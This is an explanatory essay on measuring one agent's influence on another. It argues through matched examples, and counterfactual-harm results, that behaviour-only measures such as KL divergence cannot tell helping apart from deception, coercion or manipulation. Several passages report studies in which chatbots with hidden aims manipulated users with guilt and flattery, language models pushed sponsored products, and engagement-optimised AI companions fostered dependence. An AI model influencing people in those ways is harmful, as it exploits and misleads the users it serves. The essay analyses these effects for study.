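# Influence with the same behavioural effect and opposite moral character

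## How one agent's influence on another is measured

Influence is a change that one agent causes in another agent's behaviour. People influence one another with advice, warnings, requests, tricks and threats, and computer programs now influence both people and other programs. Political scientists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed ways to quantify influence, and several of these depend wholly or mostly on how much the second agent's behaviour changes. It is much less clear whether such a number is morally relevant, since people resent some kinds of influence and are grateful for others.

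Take a traveller at a fork in the road. One branch crosses a bridge and the other goes the long way round through a valley. With nobody about, the traveller would take the bridge road with probability 0.8. But a farmer at the fork says, truthfully, that a flood has carried the bridge away, and the probability drops to 0.1. (It does not drop to zero, because the traveller may not believe the farmer.)

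An *action distribution* is the list of probabilities with which an agent takes each of its possible actions in a given situation. Before the farmer speaks, the traveller has a probability of 0.8 of taking the bridge and 0.2 of taking the valley. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The farmer is the *influencer*, and the traveller, whose behaviour changes, is the *target*. With people, a researcher has to estimate these probabilities by watching many similar travellers. A software agent often computes them explicitly before it picks an action, which is one reason formal measures of influence have become popular in machine learning.

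### From two distributions to one number

The simplest measure of influence is the difference between two probabilities. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl took the probability that someone responds in a certain way when another person acts, and subtracted the probability of the same response when the other person does not act. In his example, a student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks Jones to read it, the chance stays the same, so the request has a power of zero. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones in the course, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so the threat has a power of 0.98. By the same arithmetic, the farmer's power over the choice of the valley road is 0.9 minus 0.2, or 0.7. Dahl remarks that the measure does not depend on the intent of the person who exerts the power.

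Subtraction handles one response at a time. A driver choosing among six exits has six probabilities, all of which may shift at once, and a researcher who wants a single figure needs a way to combine the shifts. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P is the action distribution under the influence, and Q is the *reference distribution*, which P is compared with. For each action, one divides its probability under P by its probability under Q, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the probability under P. The divergence is the sum of these values over all actions. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

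Compared with silence, the warning lowers the traveller's probability of choosing the bridge from 0.8 to 0.1, which contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.8) = −0.30 bits. It raises the probability of choosing the valley from 0.2 to 0.9, which contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.2) = 1.95 bits. The warning has therefore moved the traveller's action distribution by 1.65 bits.

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive whenever they differ. Exchanging P and Q generally changes the result (here to 1.97 bits), so it is not a true distance. It is infinite if the target now does something that had zero probability under the reference. Unlike Dahl's difference, it has no sign, so the 1.65 bits measures the size of the change but not which road the traveller now prefers.

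The measured influence also depends on the choice of Q. The obvious choice is what the target does when nobody says anything, but the best-known measure of influence between artificial agents uses a different one.

### The social influence measure

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues tried to get independently trained agents to coordinate. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their agents earned rewards in a simulated game, plus a bonus for influencing the other agents. To calculate the bonus, the researchers needed a definition of influence that a computer could evaluate at every step of the game.

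Jaques and colleagues start from the target's action distribution given what the influencer actually did. After the farmer's warning, the traveller's probabilities are 0.1 for the bridge and 0.9 for the valley. The next step is to work out what the target would have done if the influencer had acted differently in the same situation. If the farmer had kept quiet, the probabilities would have been 0.8 and 0.2. Jaques and colleagues average the target's distributions over everything the influencer might have done, weighting each by how likely the influencer was to do it. If the farmer warns one traveller in four, the average probability is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.625, for the bridge and 0.375 for the valley. The influence of the warning is the KL divergence of the actual distribution from this average, called the reference distribution, and comes to 0.87 bits.

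In symbols, with k for the influencer, j for the target, a for an action and s for the target's situation:

$$c=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(a^j\mid \tilde a^k,s)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s)\Big]$$

The tilde marks the actions that the influencer might have taken. If there are several targets, the influencer's bonus is the sum over all of them. In the simplest version of the experiment, the computer reads the target's probabilities directly from the target's program. In a later version, each agent learns to predict what the others will do and calculates its influence from those predictions.

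Because the reference is an average over the influencer's own habits, one and the same warning can score very differently:

| How often the farmer warns | Reference distribution (bridge / valley) | Influence of one warning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1.65 bits |
| One time in four | 0.625 / 0.375 | 0.87 bits |
| One time in two | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.42 bits |
| Always | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0 bits |

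The traveller behaves identically in all four rows. A farmer who warns everybody scores zero, even though every traveller would have acted differently without the warning. The measure captures how much another agent's behaviour depends on which action the influencer takes, given the influencer's usual mix of actions. Rewarding this is sensible in a game where agents should learn to signal, but it differs slightly from the ordinary meaning of "influence".

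The same averaging ties the measure to *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Formally, the mutual information between two agents' actions is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the distribution that would hold if each agent kept its own habits but the two actions had nothing to do with each other. The joint probability of a pair of actions is the probability of the influencer's action times the probability of the target's action given it. When one puts this product into the KL formula, the influencer's probability appears both above and below the line of the fraction and cancels. What remains, once one groups the terms by the influencer's action, is

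$$I(A^k;A^j\mid s)=\sum_{a^k}p(a^k\mid s)\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s)\;\|\;p(a^j\mid s)\big]$$

The divergence inside the sum is the influence score of a single action, so mutual information is the average score, weighted by how often the influencer takes each action. If a farmer warns the traveller one time in four, a warning scores 0.87 bits and a silence 0.10 (silence also shifts the traveller's choice slightly from the average), and the weighted average is about 0.30 bits. Calculating mutual information directly gives the same result, because learning whether the farmer spoke reduces uncertainty about the traveller's road from 0.954 bits to 0.659 on average.

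Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for the score of the particular action it took, not for the average score, which is the mutual information between the two agents. Mutual information is symmetric, whereas the single-action score measures influence in one direction, from influencer to target, and lets an agent learn which of its actions had the effect. Using other divergences in place of KL made little difference in their experiments. Similar measures are still in use. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) defines influence within teams of language-model agents as the mutual information between one agent's action and the text another agent produces next, given the history so far.

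### Two related measures

In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) take a statistical approach. They draw a system as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and treat each arrow as a wire that carries a signal. To measure an arrow's strength, they imagine cutting the wire and feeding the receiving end random signals, in the same overall proportions as the sender's real ones. The strength is the KL divergence of the system's original distribution from the distribution after the cut. In their example, the arrow runs from vaccination to infection, and cutting it means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of people's ages and wishes.

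When a single cause acts on a single effect, this strength equals the mutual information between them, so for the farmer and the traveller it equals the average of the social influence score. The two measures differ when influencer and target respond to the same circumstances. Suppose the farmer always warns when it rains and never otherwise, and the traveller can see the rain. The farmer was certain to warn in the rain, so the social influence score is zero, as in the last row of the table. Janzing and colleagues instead feed the cut wire with the farmer's mix of warnings and silences across all days, wet and dry. Their measure therefore stays above zero if the traveller would have chosen differently had the farmer been silent in the rain.

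Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only advise a person. In each round the person follows the advice with some probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Oberman measures the adviser's power with *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. (For the warned and unwarned traveller this is 0.7, the same as Dahl's figure, because the two measures always agree when there are only two actions.) The distance is measured from the person's behaviour with no adviser, and in any one round it can be at most ε. If a driver obeys three in ten of a navigation system's instructions, and each instruction differs from the driver's own plan, the distance from unaided driving is 0.3.

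Oberman measures the distance over the person's action and the resulting state of the world together, because a measure on states alone would miss an adviser who took over a person's choices in a setting where the state never changed. The full definition of power covers all rounds, with less weight on later ones, and takes the largest distance that any messaging policy could produce. Unlike the farmer's score, which depends on the farmer's actual behaviour, it measures what the adviser could do.

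### What goes into the calculation

Strictly, a *behaviour-only measure* is one that a researcher can compute solely from the target's action distributions with and without the influence. Dahl's subtraction and the KL divergence between the warned and unwarned traveller's action distributions both meet that standard. The three later measures do not quite meet it. Jaques and colleagues also need to know how often the influencer takes each action, and they hold the target's situation fixed, including its memory of earlier steps. Janzing and colleagues need the joint distribution of everything that acts directly on the target. Oberman includes the next state of the world and the range of messages open to the adviser.

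These additions concern circumstances, frequencies and consequences. All three measures compare the probabilities of what happens under the influence with the probabilities under some reference. None of them takes into account whether the farmer's statement was true, what the farmer believed or wanted, or whether the traveller was glad of it afterwards. The next state in Oberman's measure could be a ruined one, but total variation distance does not rank states, and Oberman accepts that a small displacement and a catastrophic one can receive the same value. The capacity to derail a person therefore counts the same as the capacity to help. Oberman defends this as correct for a measure of threat, and accounts for help in a separate index that requires the person's own utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the person values them.

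The social influence reward is neutral in the same way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes it as rewarding an agent for affecting other agents' actions, whether or not it or they benefit. Jaques and colleagues found that the reward increased cooperation in their games, but warned that an agent may also be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way.

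### Kinds of influence

Ordinary moral terms classify influence differently. *Helping* is influence that leaves the target better off by the target's own standards. *Persuasion* is offering the target reasons or evidence that the influencer thinks are good, and leaving the target to weigh them. *Deception* is intentionally getting the target to believe something that the influencer does not believe. *Manipulation* is influence that works through a fault or weakness in the target's reasoning, or through improper pressure short of coercion. *Coercion* is getting the target to act by threatening harm. The speaker would cause the harm in a threat, but not in a warning such as the farmer's.

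These are working definitions, and philosophers dispute them. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* counts the use of force, as well as threats, as coercion. Manipulation is the hardest to define. *Interpersonal Manipulation* reports that the most influential account treats it as a kind of trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places it alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and finds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, says that distinguishing it from persuasion, coercion and physical force is both important and difficult.

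The kinds also overlap, since a threat can be a bluff and a helpful person can lie. But most people would think it matters a good deal which kind occurred at the fork. Suppose someone knew only the traveller's probabilities, the farmer's habits and the 1.65 bits between warning and silence. Could they tell whether the farmer had helped, manipulated or coerced the traveller?

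## Paired cases with the same change in behaviour

One way to find out is to construct cases in which the traveller's probabilities change by the same amount but the farmer acts quite differently. Two such cases form a *matched pair* if they have the same values for the data a measure uses but differ in moral character, meaning whether the influencer helps, manipulates or coerces. The probabilities in these pairs are assumed rather than observed, and how realistic they are is a separate question.

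### Four messages at the fork

As before, the traveller turns back from the bridge and takes the valley road with probability 0.2 if nobody speaks, and with probability 0.9 after hearing the farmer. But now there are four possible cases. In the first, the farmer says truthfully that a flood has carried the bridge away. In the second, the farmer says the same thing although the bridge is sound, to keep people away from the orchard beside it. In the third, the farmer threatens to set the dogs on anyone who crosses, and means it. In the fourth, the farmer makes the same threat but owns no dogs.

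| Message | Is it true? | Who would cause the harm, according to the message? | Probability of turning back | Divergence from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | Yes | The river | 0.9 | 1.65 bits |
| Invented danger | No | The river | 0.9 | 1.65 bits |
| Real threat | Yes | The farmer | 0.9 | 1.65 bits |
| Bluff | No | The farmer | 0.9 | 1.65 bits |

The last column is the same in every row because it is calculated only from 0.2 and 0.9. Dahl's subtraction and total variation distance use the same two numbers, so they also give the same result for every row.

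Most people would thank the farmer for the honest warning and object to the other three messages, though not all for the same reason. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, the philosopher Anderson likens the difference between a false warning and a bluff to the difference between fraud and robbery. Someone could keep you indoors by lying that you are going to be attacked. If they say a third person is planning the attack, it is not clear that they have committed any crime against you, but if they credibly say they will attack you themselves, that may well be an assault.

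### How often the speaker speaks

The social influence measure of Jaques and colleagues also depends on the farmer's habits, so it might seem more useful for distinguishing an honest farmer from a liar.

Suppose the bridge is out on 10% of days. An honest farmer warns travellers on exactly those days. A fabricator gives the same warning on a random 10% of days, so nine in ten of those warnings are false. The traveller cannot see the bridge from the fork and trusts both farmers equally.

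For either farmer, the reference distribution gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27, of turning back, and 0.73 of going on. The influence of a warning is therefore

$$0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.27}+0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.73}\approx 1.28\ \text{bits}$$

A silence scores about 0.02 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.145 bits. The honest farmer and the fabricator get the same result at every step.

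The measure varies with how often a farmer gives the warning, not with whether the farmer is honest. As before, a farmer who gives it every day scores zero. A fabricator who gives it every other day scores 0.42 bits per warning, with a mutual information of 0.40 bits. That is a third of the honest farmer's score per warning, but almost three times the mutual information. An honest farmer whose bridge was out half the time would get the same figures as this fabricator.

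The consequences for travellers are very different. Suppose one traveller arrives each day for 1,000 days. On average, 270 of them turn back with either farmer, but 73 walk to a missing bridge with the fabricator, compared with 10 with the honest farmer. The fabricator is silent on 90 of the 100 days when the bridge is out, and 72 of those 90 travellers go ahead. One more ignores a warning that happened to be true. The fabricator's travellers also make more unnecessary detours, with 243 avoiding a sound bridge instead of 180.

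The two farmers score the same because the calculation does not hold the state of the bridge fixed as part of the traveller's situation. If a researcher added it, the honest farmer's score would fall to zero, like that of the farmer who always warned in the rain. The fabricator, who speaks regardless of the river, would still score 1.28 bits. The measure would then distinguish the two, but by giving the liar more influence.

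### The same harm, announced by two people

The flood and the dogs are different harms, so comparing a warning about one with a threat about the other changes the harm as well as the kind of influence. Anderson has a cleaner example that is easy to adapt to the fork. A man intends to beat up anyone who crosses the bridge. In one case, a neighbour with no part in the plan tells the traveller about it. In the other, the man announces it himself.

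Both speakers tell the truth about the same beating, and they could even use the same sentence: "Anyone who crosses that bridge will get hurt." If the traveller believes them equally, the probability of turning back rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in both cases. The difference is that the man could remove the danger by changing his mind, whereas the neighbour can only report it. Anderson thinks the neighbour may be doing the traveller a great favour. The man is using his power over the traveller to close off a road.

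Employers and unions argue about the difference between a forecast and a threat. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a ruling under American labour law that lets employers express any view or argument about a union, so long as it contains "no threat of reprisal or force or promise of benefit". According to the blog, drawing that line requires considering the employer's power to fire people. "A union would lead to job losses here" may be an economic forecast when a newspaper columnist writes it and a threat when it comes from the person who decides who keeps their job. An employee might vote the same way after hearing it from either of them.

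### One notification, two users

In the cases so far, the speaker or the message varies. It is also possible to keep both the same and vary the target.

On some evenings, a language-learning app notifies its users that a new lesson is ready. Two users each open the app on 60% of evenings without the notification and 90% of evenings with it. One plans to do a lesson every evening but forgets on 40% of evenings without the notification. The other is trying to quit after staying up too late competing on the app's leaderboard, and stays away on 40% of those evenings. The notification cuts both the first user's missed evenings and the second user's successful ones to 10%.

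Opening the app contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) = 0.53 bits to the divergence, and staying away contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) = −0.20 bits. The total is about 0.33 bits for both users.

In both cases the notification is true and contains no threat, and the same program sends it for the same commercial purpose. Only the users' own aims differ. If helping people means leaving them better off in their own terms, the notification helps the user who planned a lesson and works against the one who is quitting. The second case is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites multiple studies in which AI products that developers had optimised for engagement, such as some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence.

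Whether the notification also *manipulates* the second user is less clear. It exploits a habit the user is struggling to break, which is enough on some definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines manipulation by its process, as deliberately circumventing or depreciating someone's capacity to reason. A program that cannot tell the two users apart is not deliberately doing this to only one of them. If the company knew that the second user was trying to quit and sent the notification for that reason, the case for manipulation would be much stronger, but the sender's knowledge and purpose would then also differ between the cases. Without that difference, the pair separates helping from hindering, but separates helping from manipulating only if manipulation does not require intent.

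### Advice with and without a commission

The last pair varies the speaker's reason. A farmer recommends the valley road because there is a good inn halfway along it, and the traveller's probability of going that way rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The inn is good, and the traveller enjoys lunch there. In one version the farmer gives this advice because the traveller looks tired, and in the other because the innkeeper pays the farmer for every guest.

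This is the least clear-cut of the pairs. The traveller gets the same true advice and the same lunch, and some people will feel that the paid farmer has done nothing worse than fail to mention the payment. One reason to object is that the farmer's motive affects what the farmer would have said in other circumstances. If the inn had been terrible, the kind farmer would have kept quiet, but the paid farmer might have recommended it anyway.

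That is also why identical advice is a strong assumption. In practice, a commission often changes the advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading language models recommended a sponsored flight, costing about twice as much as the alternative, after only a gentle nudge. It also tested requests that users could add to counter this. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged over ten open-source models, so these models were able to give different advice.

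In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with a chatbot. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, either harmful (making the user more dependent, for example) or prosocial. They drew on the same set of manipulative tactics for both, including guilt and flattery. Participants were twice as likely to shift towards the harmful belief when the chatbot's aim was harmful. The aim also changed what the chatbot argued for, so these conversations are not strictly a matched pair.

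The researchers also had automated judges score each conversation for general persuasiveness and for manipulation, dishonesty and similar faults. Only the persuasiveness score correlated significantly with how far the participant's belief moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. In these conversations, at least, the size of the change in belief was a poor indicator of the methods used.

### The facts that differ

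| Pair | Change in probability | Divergence from silence | Fact that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning and invented danger | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.65 bits | Truth |
| True warning and true threat of the same harm | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.65 bits | Control of the harm |
| Reminder to someone who planned a lesson and someone trying to quit | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.33 bits | The target's own aims |
| Advice for the target's sake and for a commission | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.65 bits | The speaker's reason |

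These facts can vary independently. A farmer might threaten the traveller with dogs only to keep them off a rotten bridge, and Anderson points out that someone who makes a threat may want what is best for the other person. A farmer on commission might tell a lie that happens to suit the traveller. If each fact has two possible values, there are sixteen combinations, and any of them could in principle accompany a rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

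### Would the target trust both speakers equally?

The pairs that involve two speakers assume that the target responds to both in the same way. For the road case, this means that the traveller believes the liar as readily as the honest farmer. (The reminder case needs a different assumption, that two people with opposite aims have the same habits and respond equally to a notification. Real users may well not.)

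Equal trust in honest and dishonest speakers is fairly realistic for a single meeting between strangers. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, describes a theory that people believe what they hear by default, so they are right about honest messages and wrong about lies. They do slightly better when researchers ask them to look out for lies. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* summarises a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which 24,483 judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. They therefore believed 53% of the lies, not far short of the figure for truths.

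A gap of this size would have a modest effect at the fork. Suppose that travellers who believe the farmer always turn back, and that those who don't act as if nobody had spoken. For 90% to turn back after an honest warning, 87.5% must believe it. If travellers believe lies only 53/61 as often as honest warnings, about 76% believe the invented danger and 81% turn back. The divergence drops from 1.65 to 1.23 bits. But an honest farmer with a shifty manner, whom only 76% of travellers believed, would also produce a divergence of 1.23 bits. The drop reflects how much travellers trust the farmer, which is only loosely connected with the farmer's honesty.

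The alarm calls of fork-tailed drongos, birds of the Kalahari Desert, are a naturally occurring matched pair. Drongos give these calls when they see a predator, and also when they want to steal food from meerkats and from other birds called pied babblers. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reports that the zoologist Tom Flower played recordings of both kinds of alarm to the victims. They were just as likely to abandon their food after a false alarm as after a true one, though other drongo calls did not have this effect. About three in four of the drongos' alarms are false. Fleeing can still be sensible, because an animal that flees a false alarm loses only a meal, while one that ignores a true alarm may be killed. If one alarm in four is true, fleeing is the better choice whenever staying put in front of a predator is, on average, worse than losing four meals. Similarly, a traveller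 who hears that a bridge is down might turn back even while half suspecting a lie.

Repetition weakens this trust. National Geographic reported that babblers ignored an alarm once they had heard the same type three times, but fled if the third alarm imitated a different species. Drongos exploit this by switching calls, which they did on 74 of the 151 occasions when Flower's team recorded them trying to rob the same target repeatedly.

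The same thing would happen to the fabricator at the fork. When the fabricator gives a warning, the bridge is out one time in ten, the same as on other days. A traveller who came by daily and kept a record would learn to ignore the warnings, and would turn back with probability 0.2 whether or not the fabricator spoke. The fabricator's influence would then be zero, while the honest farmer's would remain at 1.28 bits or rise. Jaques and colleagues made this point about their own agents, which met repeatedly. A speaker gained nothing by sending unreliable messages because it would lose influence over the listener. Jaques and colleagues add that this may not hold for one-off interactions. Pairing the honest warning with the invented danger is therefore realistic among strangers but much less so among neighbours.

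Even then, targets may learn whom to trust rather than which messages are true. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played hawk alarms to Siberian jays that were feeding alone in northern Sweden. The birds fled after 0.3 seconds on average if the call came from a former member of their group, and after 9.2 seconds if it came from a stranger. In a second experiment, they took 20 seconds to leave after a neighbour's call, which was no faster than after a stranger's. Neighbouring jays often give false alarms to get at food, but all the recordings came from birds looking at a stuffed hawk, so the jays were slow to heed neighbours even when the alarms were genuine.

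Equal trust is harder to judge with threats, because people believe threats and warnings on different grounds. Anderson suggests that a false warning is credible if people generally believe in that kind of danger, or if the speaker has a good reputation. A threat is credible if the speaker seems able and willing to carry it out, the target has no easy way to dodge or retaliate, and there is reason to think that obeying will avert the harm. A respected but frail neighbour could warn someone of a beating very effectively but could not credibly threaten one. The pair works only if the man at the bridge is as frightening as the neighbour is trustworthy. The pair also gives the traveller only two options, whereas a threatened person might argue, call the police or come back with friends.

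The two commission cases can easily produce the same change in behaviour as long as the traveller does not know about the payment. Disclosing it may make less difference than one would expect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were designated as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned people about the promotion in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a statistically significant difference from 61.2%. No group had a chatbot that recommended books purely on merit, so the experiment can compare disclosed promotion with hidden promotion,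 but not with impartial advice.

The participants cared somewhat about the motive. Salvi and colleagues let them swap their book for a dollar, then offered the choice again after revealing which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book then fell by about five percentage points among people whom a chatbot had actively persuaded, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search engine. The fall was just as large among those who had known about the sponsorship all along.

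## The argument that behaviour alone cannot separate the pairs

The farmer's honest warning and the farmer's lie both scored 1.65 bits. This might suggest that KL divergence is the wrong formula, and that a better one would tell the two apart. But no formula can do so if it uses only the traveller's action distributions, because a function always gives the same output for the same input:

1. A behaviour-only measure calculates its result from two action distributions: P, with the influence, and Q, without it.
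2. The honest warning and the invented danger have the same P and the same Q.
3. The measure therefore gives the same result for both.
4. The farmer helps the traveller in one case and deceives the traveller in the other.
5. So no behaviour-only measure can correctly classify both cases.

The proof holds for any divergence, and even for a neural network trained on millions of examples, as long as the network receives only the two distributions. Adding randomness does not separate the pair either, because the measure would return "helped" and "deceived" with the same probabilities for both farmers. A single matched pair is enough to show that a measure does not define moral character.

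Statisticians use the same test to decide what they can learn from data. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) defines a quantity as *identifiable* if it has the same value in every admissible model that would produce the same observable data. The moral character of the farmer's statement is not identifiable from P and Q, since an honest farmer and a liar can both produce them.

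### What the proof depends on

The logic is hard to dispute, so any disagreement has to be about whether exact pairs exist and what counts as behaviour.

Farmers differ in how trustworthy they seem, so an honest warning and a lie can have the same effect even if the average effects differ. Suppose that honest warnings turn back anywhere from 60% to 95% of travellers, depending on the farmer, and lies anywhere from 50% to 90%. Then every value between 60% and 90% gives a matched pair, an honest warning and a lie that turn back the same share of travellers. If every honest warning instead turned back exactly 90% and every lie exactly 81%, a cut-off at 85% would separate them perfectly.

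Near-matches are also a problem in practice, because a researcher has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of travellers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 89% at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need to watch nearly 15,000 travellers for each farmer.

Exact pairs become harder to find as the data become more detailed. With two roads, only one probability has to match in each distribution, but with six exits, five do. If "behaviour" includes what the traveller does the next day, after finding the bridge intact, the honest warning and the lie may no longer match. The proof applies only to a particular set of data, so anyone who adds data, such as by recording behaviour over several days, has to look for a new pair.

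The claim that behaviour cannot separate the cases depends partly on how broadly "behaviour" is defined. If it covers everything that anybody does, including whether the farmer walked down to look at the river before speaking, then evidence about honesty is itself behavioural, and the claim is much less plausible. The claim is strongest for the measures researchers use in practice, which use only a few probabilities.

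### Which action became likelier

A more basic limitation of KL divergence is that swapping the names of the actions in both distributions does not change it, because it is a sum over actions and the order of the terms does not matter.

Suppose some cautious travellers would cross the broken bridge with probability 0.2. A farmer tells them that it is safe, and the probability rises to 0.9. The divergence is 1.65 bits, the same as when the honest farmer kept travellers off the bridge, so the measure does not distinguish between sending travellers into the river and saving them from it.

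The starting point can be the same too. A patient is equally likely to take either of two pills, one medicine and one poison. Advice that raises the probability of taking the medicine from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.53 bits, and so does advice that raises the probability of taking the poison to 0.9. The total variation distance is 0.4 in both cases.

This problem is easy to fix. Dahl's subtraction gives +0.4 for taking the medicine in one case and −0.4 in the other. A researcher could also keep the full list of probabilities, labelled by action. Neither remedy affects the main argument, because the honest warning and the invented danger make the same action more likely by the same amount. The sign is informative only to someone who already knows which pill is the medicine.

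### Two drugs with the same survival rate

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) prove a similar result about outcomes. They describe two treatments, here called the mild drug and the risky drug, for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so its survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. The risky drug cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, so its survival rate is also 80%.

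To find out who gains and who loses, Richens and colleagues suppose that three independent traits determine what happens to each patient. Half of patients are robust enough to survive the disease untreated, 40% are resistant to the mild drug, and 20% are allergic to the risky one. For every 100 patients, this gives:

| | Mild drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without the drug | 50 | 40 |
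| Survive only because of the drug | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived without the drug | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without the drug | 20 | 10 |
| **Total who survive with the drug** | **80** | **80** |

The ten patients in the third row of the risky drug's column are both robust and allergic (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The mild drug has no such patients, because at worst it has no effect. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour a treatment like the mild drug, though they cite no evidence for this.

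They define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, here giving no treatment. This is a *counterfactual* comparison, meaning one with a course of events that did not take place. If Y₁ is a patient's outcome with the drug, Y₀ is the outcome without it, and U is the patient's utility, the expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\sum_{y,\,y^*}P(Y_1=y,\;Y_0=y^*)\,\max\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\}$$

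The maximum ensures that only losses count. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies with the drug and would have lived without it, which is 0 for the mild drug and 0.1 for the risky one. Expected benefit, which counts only gains, is 0.3 for the mild drug and 0.4 for the risky one. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility. That change is 0.3 for both drugs, so the survival rates cannot distinguish them.

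### The same figures for two advisers

The same arithmetic applies to advice. Suppose a firm offers its employees two pension funds that differ only in their fees, and half the employees would choose the cheaper fund unaided. One adviser explains how fees work. Of the employees who listen, 60% follow the explanation and pick the cheaper fund, and the rest choose as they would have anyway, so 80% pick the cheaper fund in total. Another adviser teaches a catchy rule for telling the funds apart, which 80% of employees remember correctly and 20% remember backwards, so 80% again pick the cheaper fund.

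Each adviser raises the share of employees choosing the cheaper fund from 50% to 80%, a divergence of 0.28 bits. But if remembering the rule backwards is unrelated to what an employee would otherwise have chosen, the catchy rule causes ten in every hundred employees to switch from the cheaper fund to the expensive one, while the explanation causes none to.

One adviser's advice only ever helps, while the other's helps some people at the expense of others. Neither adviser has lied to or threatened anyone, so this is a simpler distinction than the one between helping and manipulating. It concerns only the employees' choices, yet behaviour-only measures cannot make it.

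Computer programs that help people make decisions can have the same effect. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies programs that help people identify what is in a blurred photograph. The program cuts 16 possible labels down to a shortlist, and the person must choose from it. This can raise average accuracy, but if the shortlist leaves out the correct label, someone who would have recognised the picture unaided will get it wrong. Straitouri and colleagues estimated that every setting they tried caused some of this harm, except the one that always showed all 16 labels. The most accurate settings caused it in more than 1% of cases.

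For these estimates, Straitouri and colleagues assume that anyone who would pick the correct label from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it. No experiment can check this assumption. A weaker assumption, about averages rather than individuals, can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm, which they found was often wide.

### Why a trial cannot show who was harmed

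Nobody can both take a drug and go without it. A trial can establish that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that the trial does not show how each person's outcome with the drug pairs with that same person's outcome without it.

The two survival rates do limit how many patients a drug could kill. Those patients must be among both the 20% who die after taking it and the 50% who would have survived without it, and there may be none. A trial of either drug is therefore compatible with any rate of harm from 0 to 20%. The mild drug's rate is at the bottom of this range and the risky drug's is in the middle.

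The same calculation applies at the fork. If 20% of travellers turn back unprompted and 90% turn back when the farmer warns them, up to 10% of all travellers could be contrary people who would have turned back without the warning but go on *because* a farmer told them not to. The two percentages do not rule this out, though few people would expect it.

Background information about individuals can narrow the range. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) describes the tightest limits that a trial allows with and without such information. Suppose doctors could test for robustness. All robust patients survive untreated or with the mild drug, but only 80% survive with the risky one. A trial that reported this group's results separately would reveal the harm exactly. Without the test, the data cannot reveal the 10%, however many patients take part.

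Richens and colleagues generalise this in a theorem. They call an objective *factual* if one can calculate its expected value from data on what an agent did, the circumstances, and what happened. Expected utility and a reward based on users' feedback are both examples. They prove that for any such objective, some change in conditions would make pursuing it cause needless harm, meaning that another action would do at least as much good on average while harming people less. This holds even if the agent retrains under the new conditions. The theorem assumes that there is a default action and at least two alternatives, and that the person's preferences depend to some extent on the outcome.

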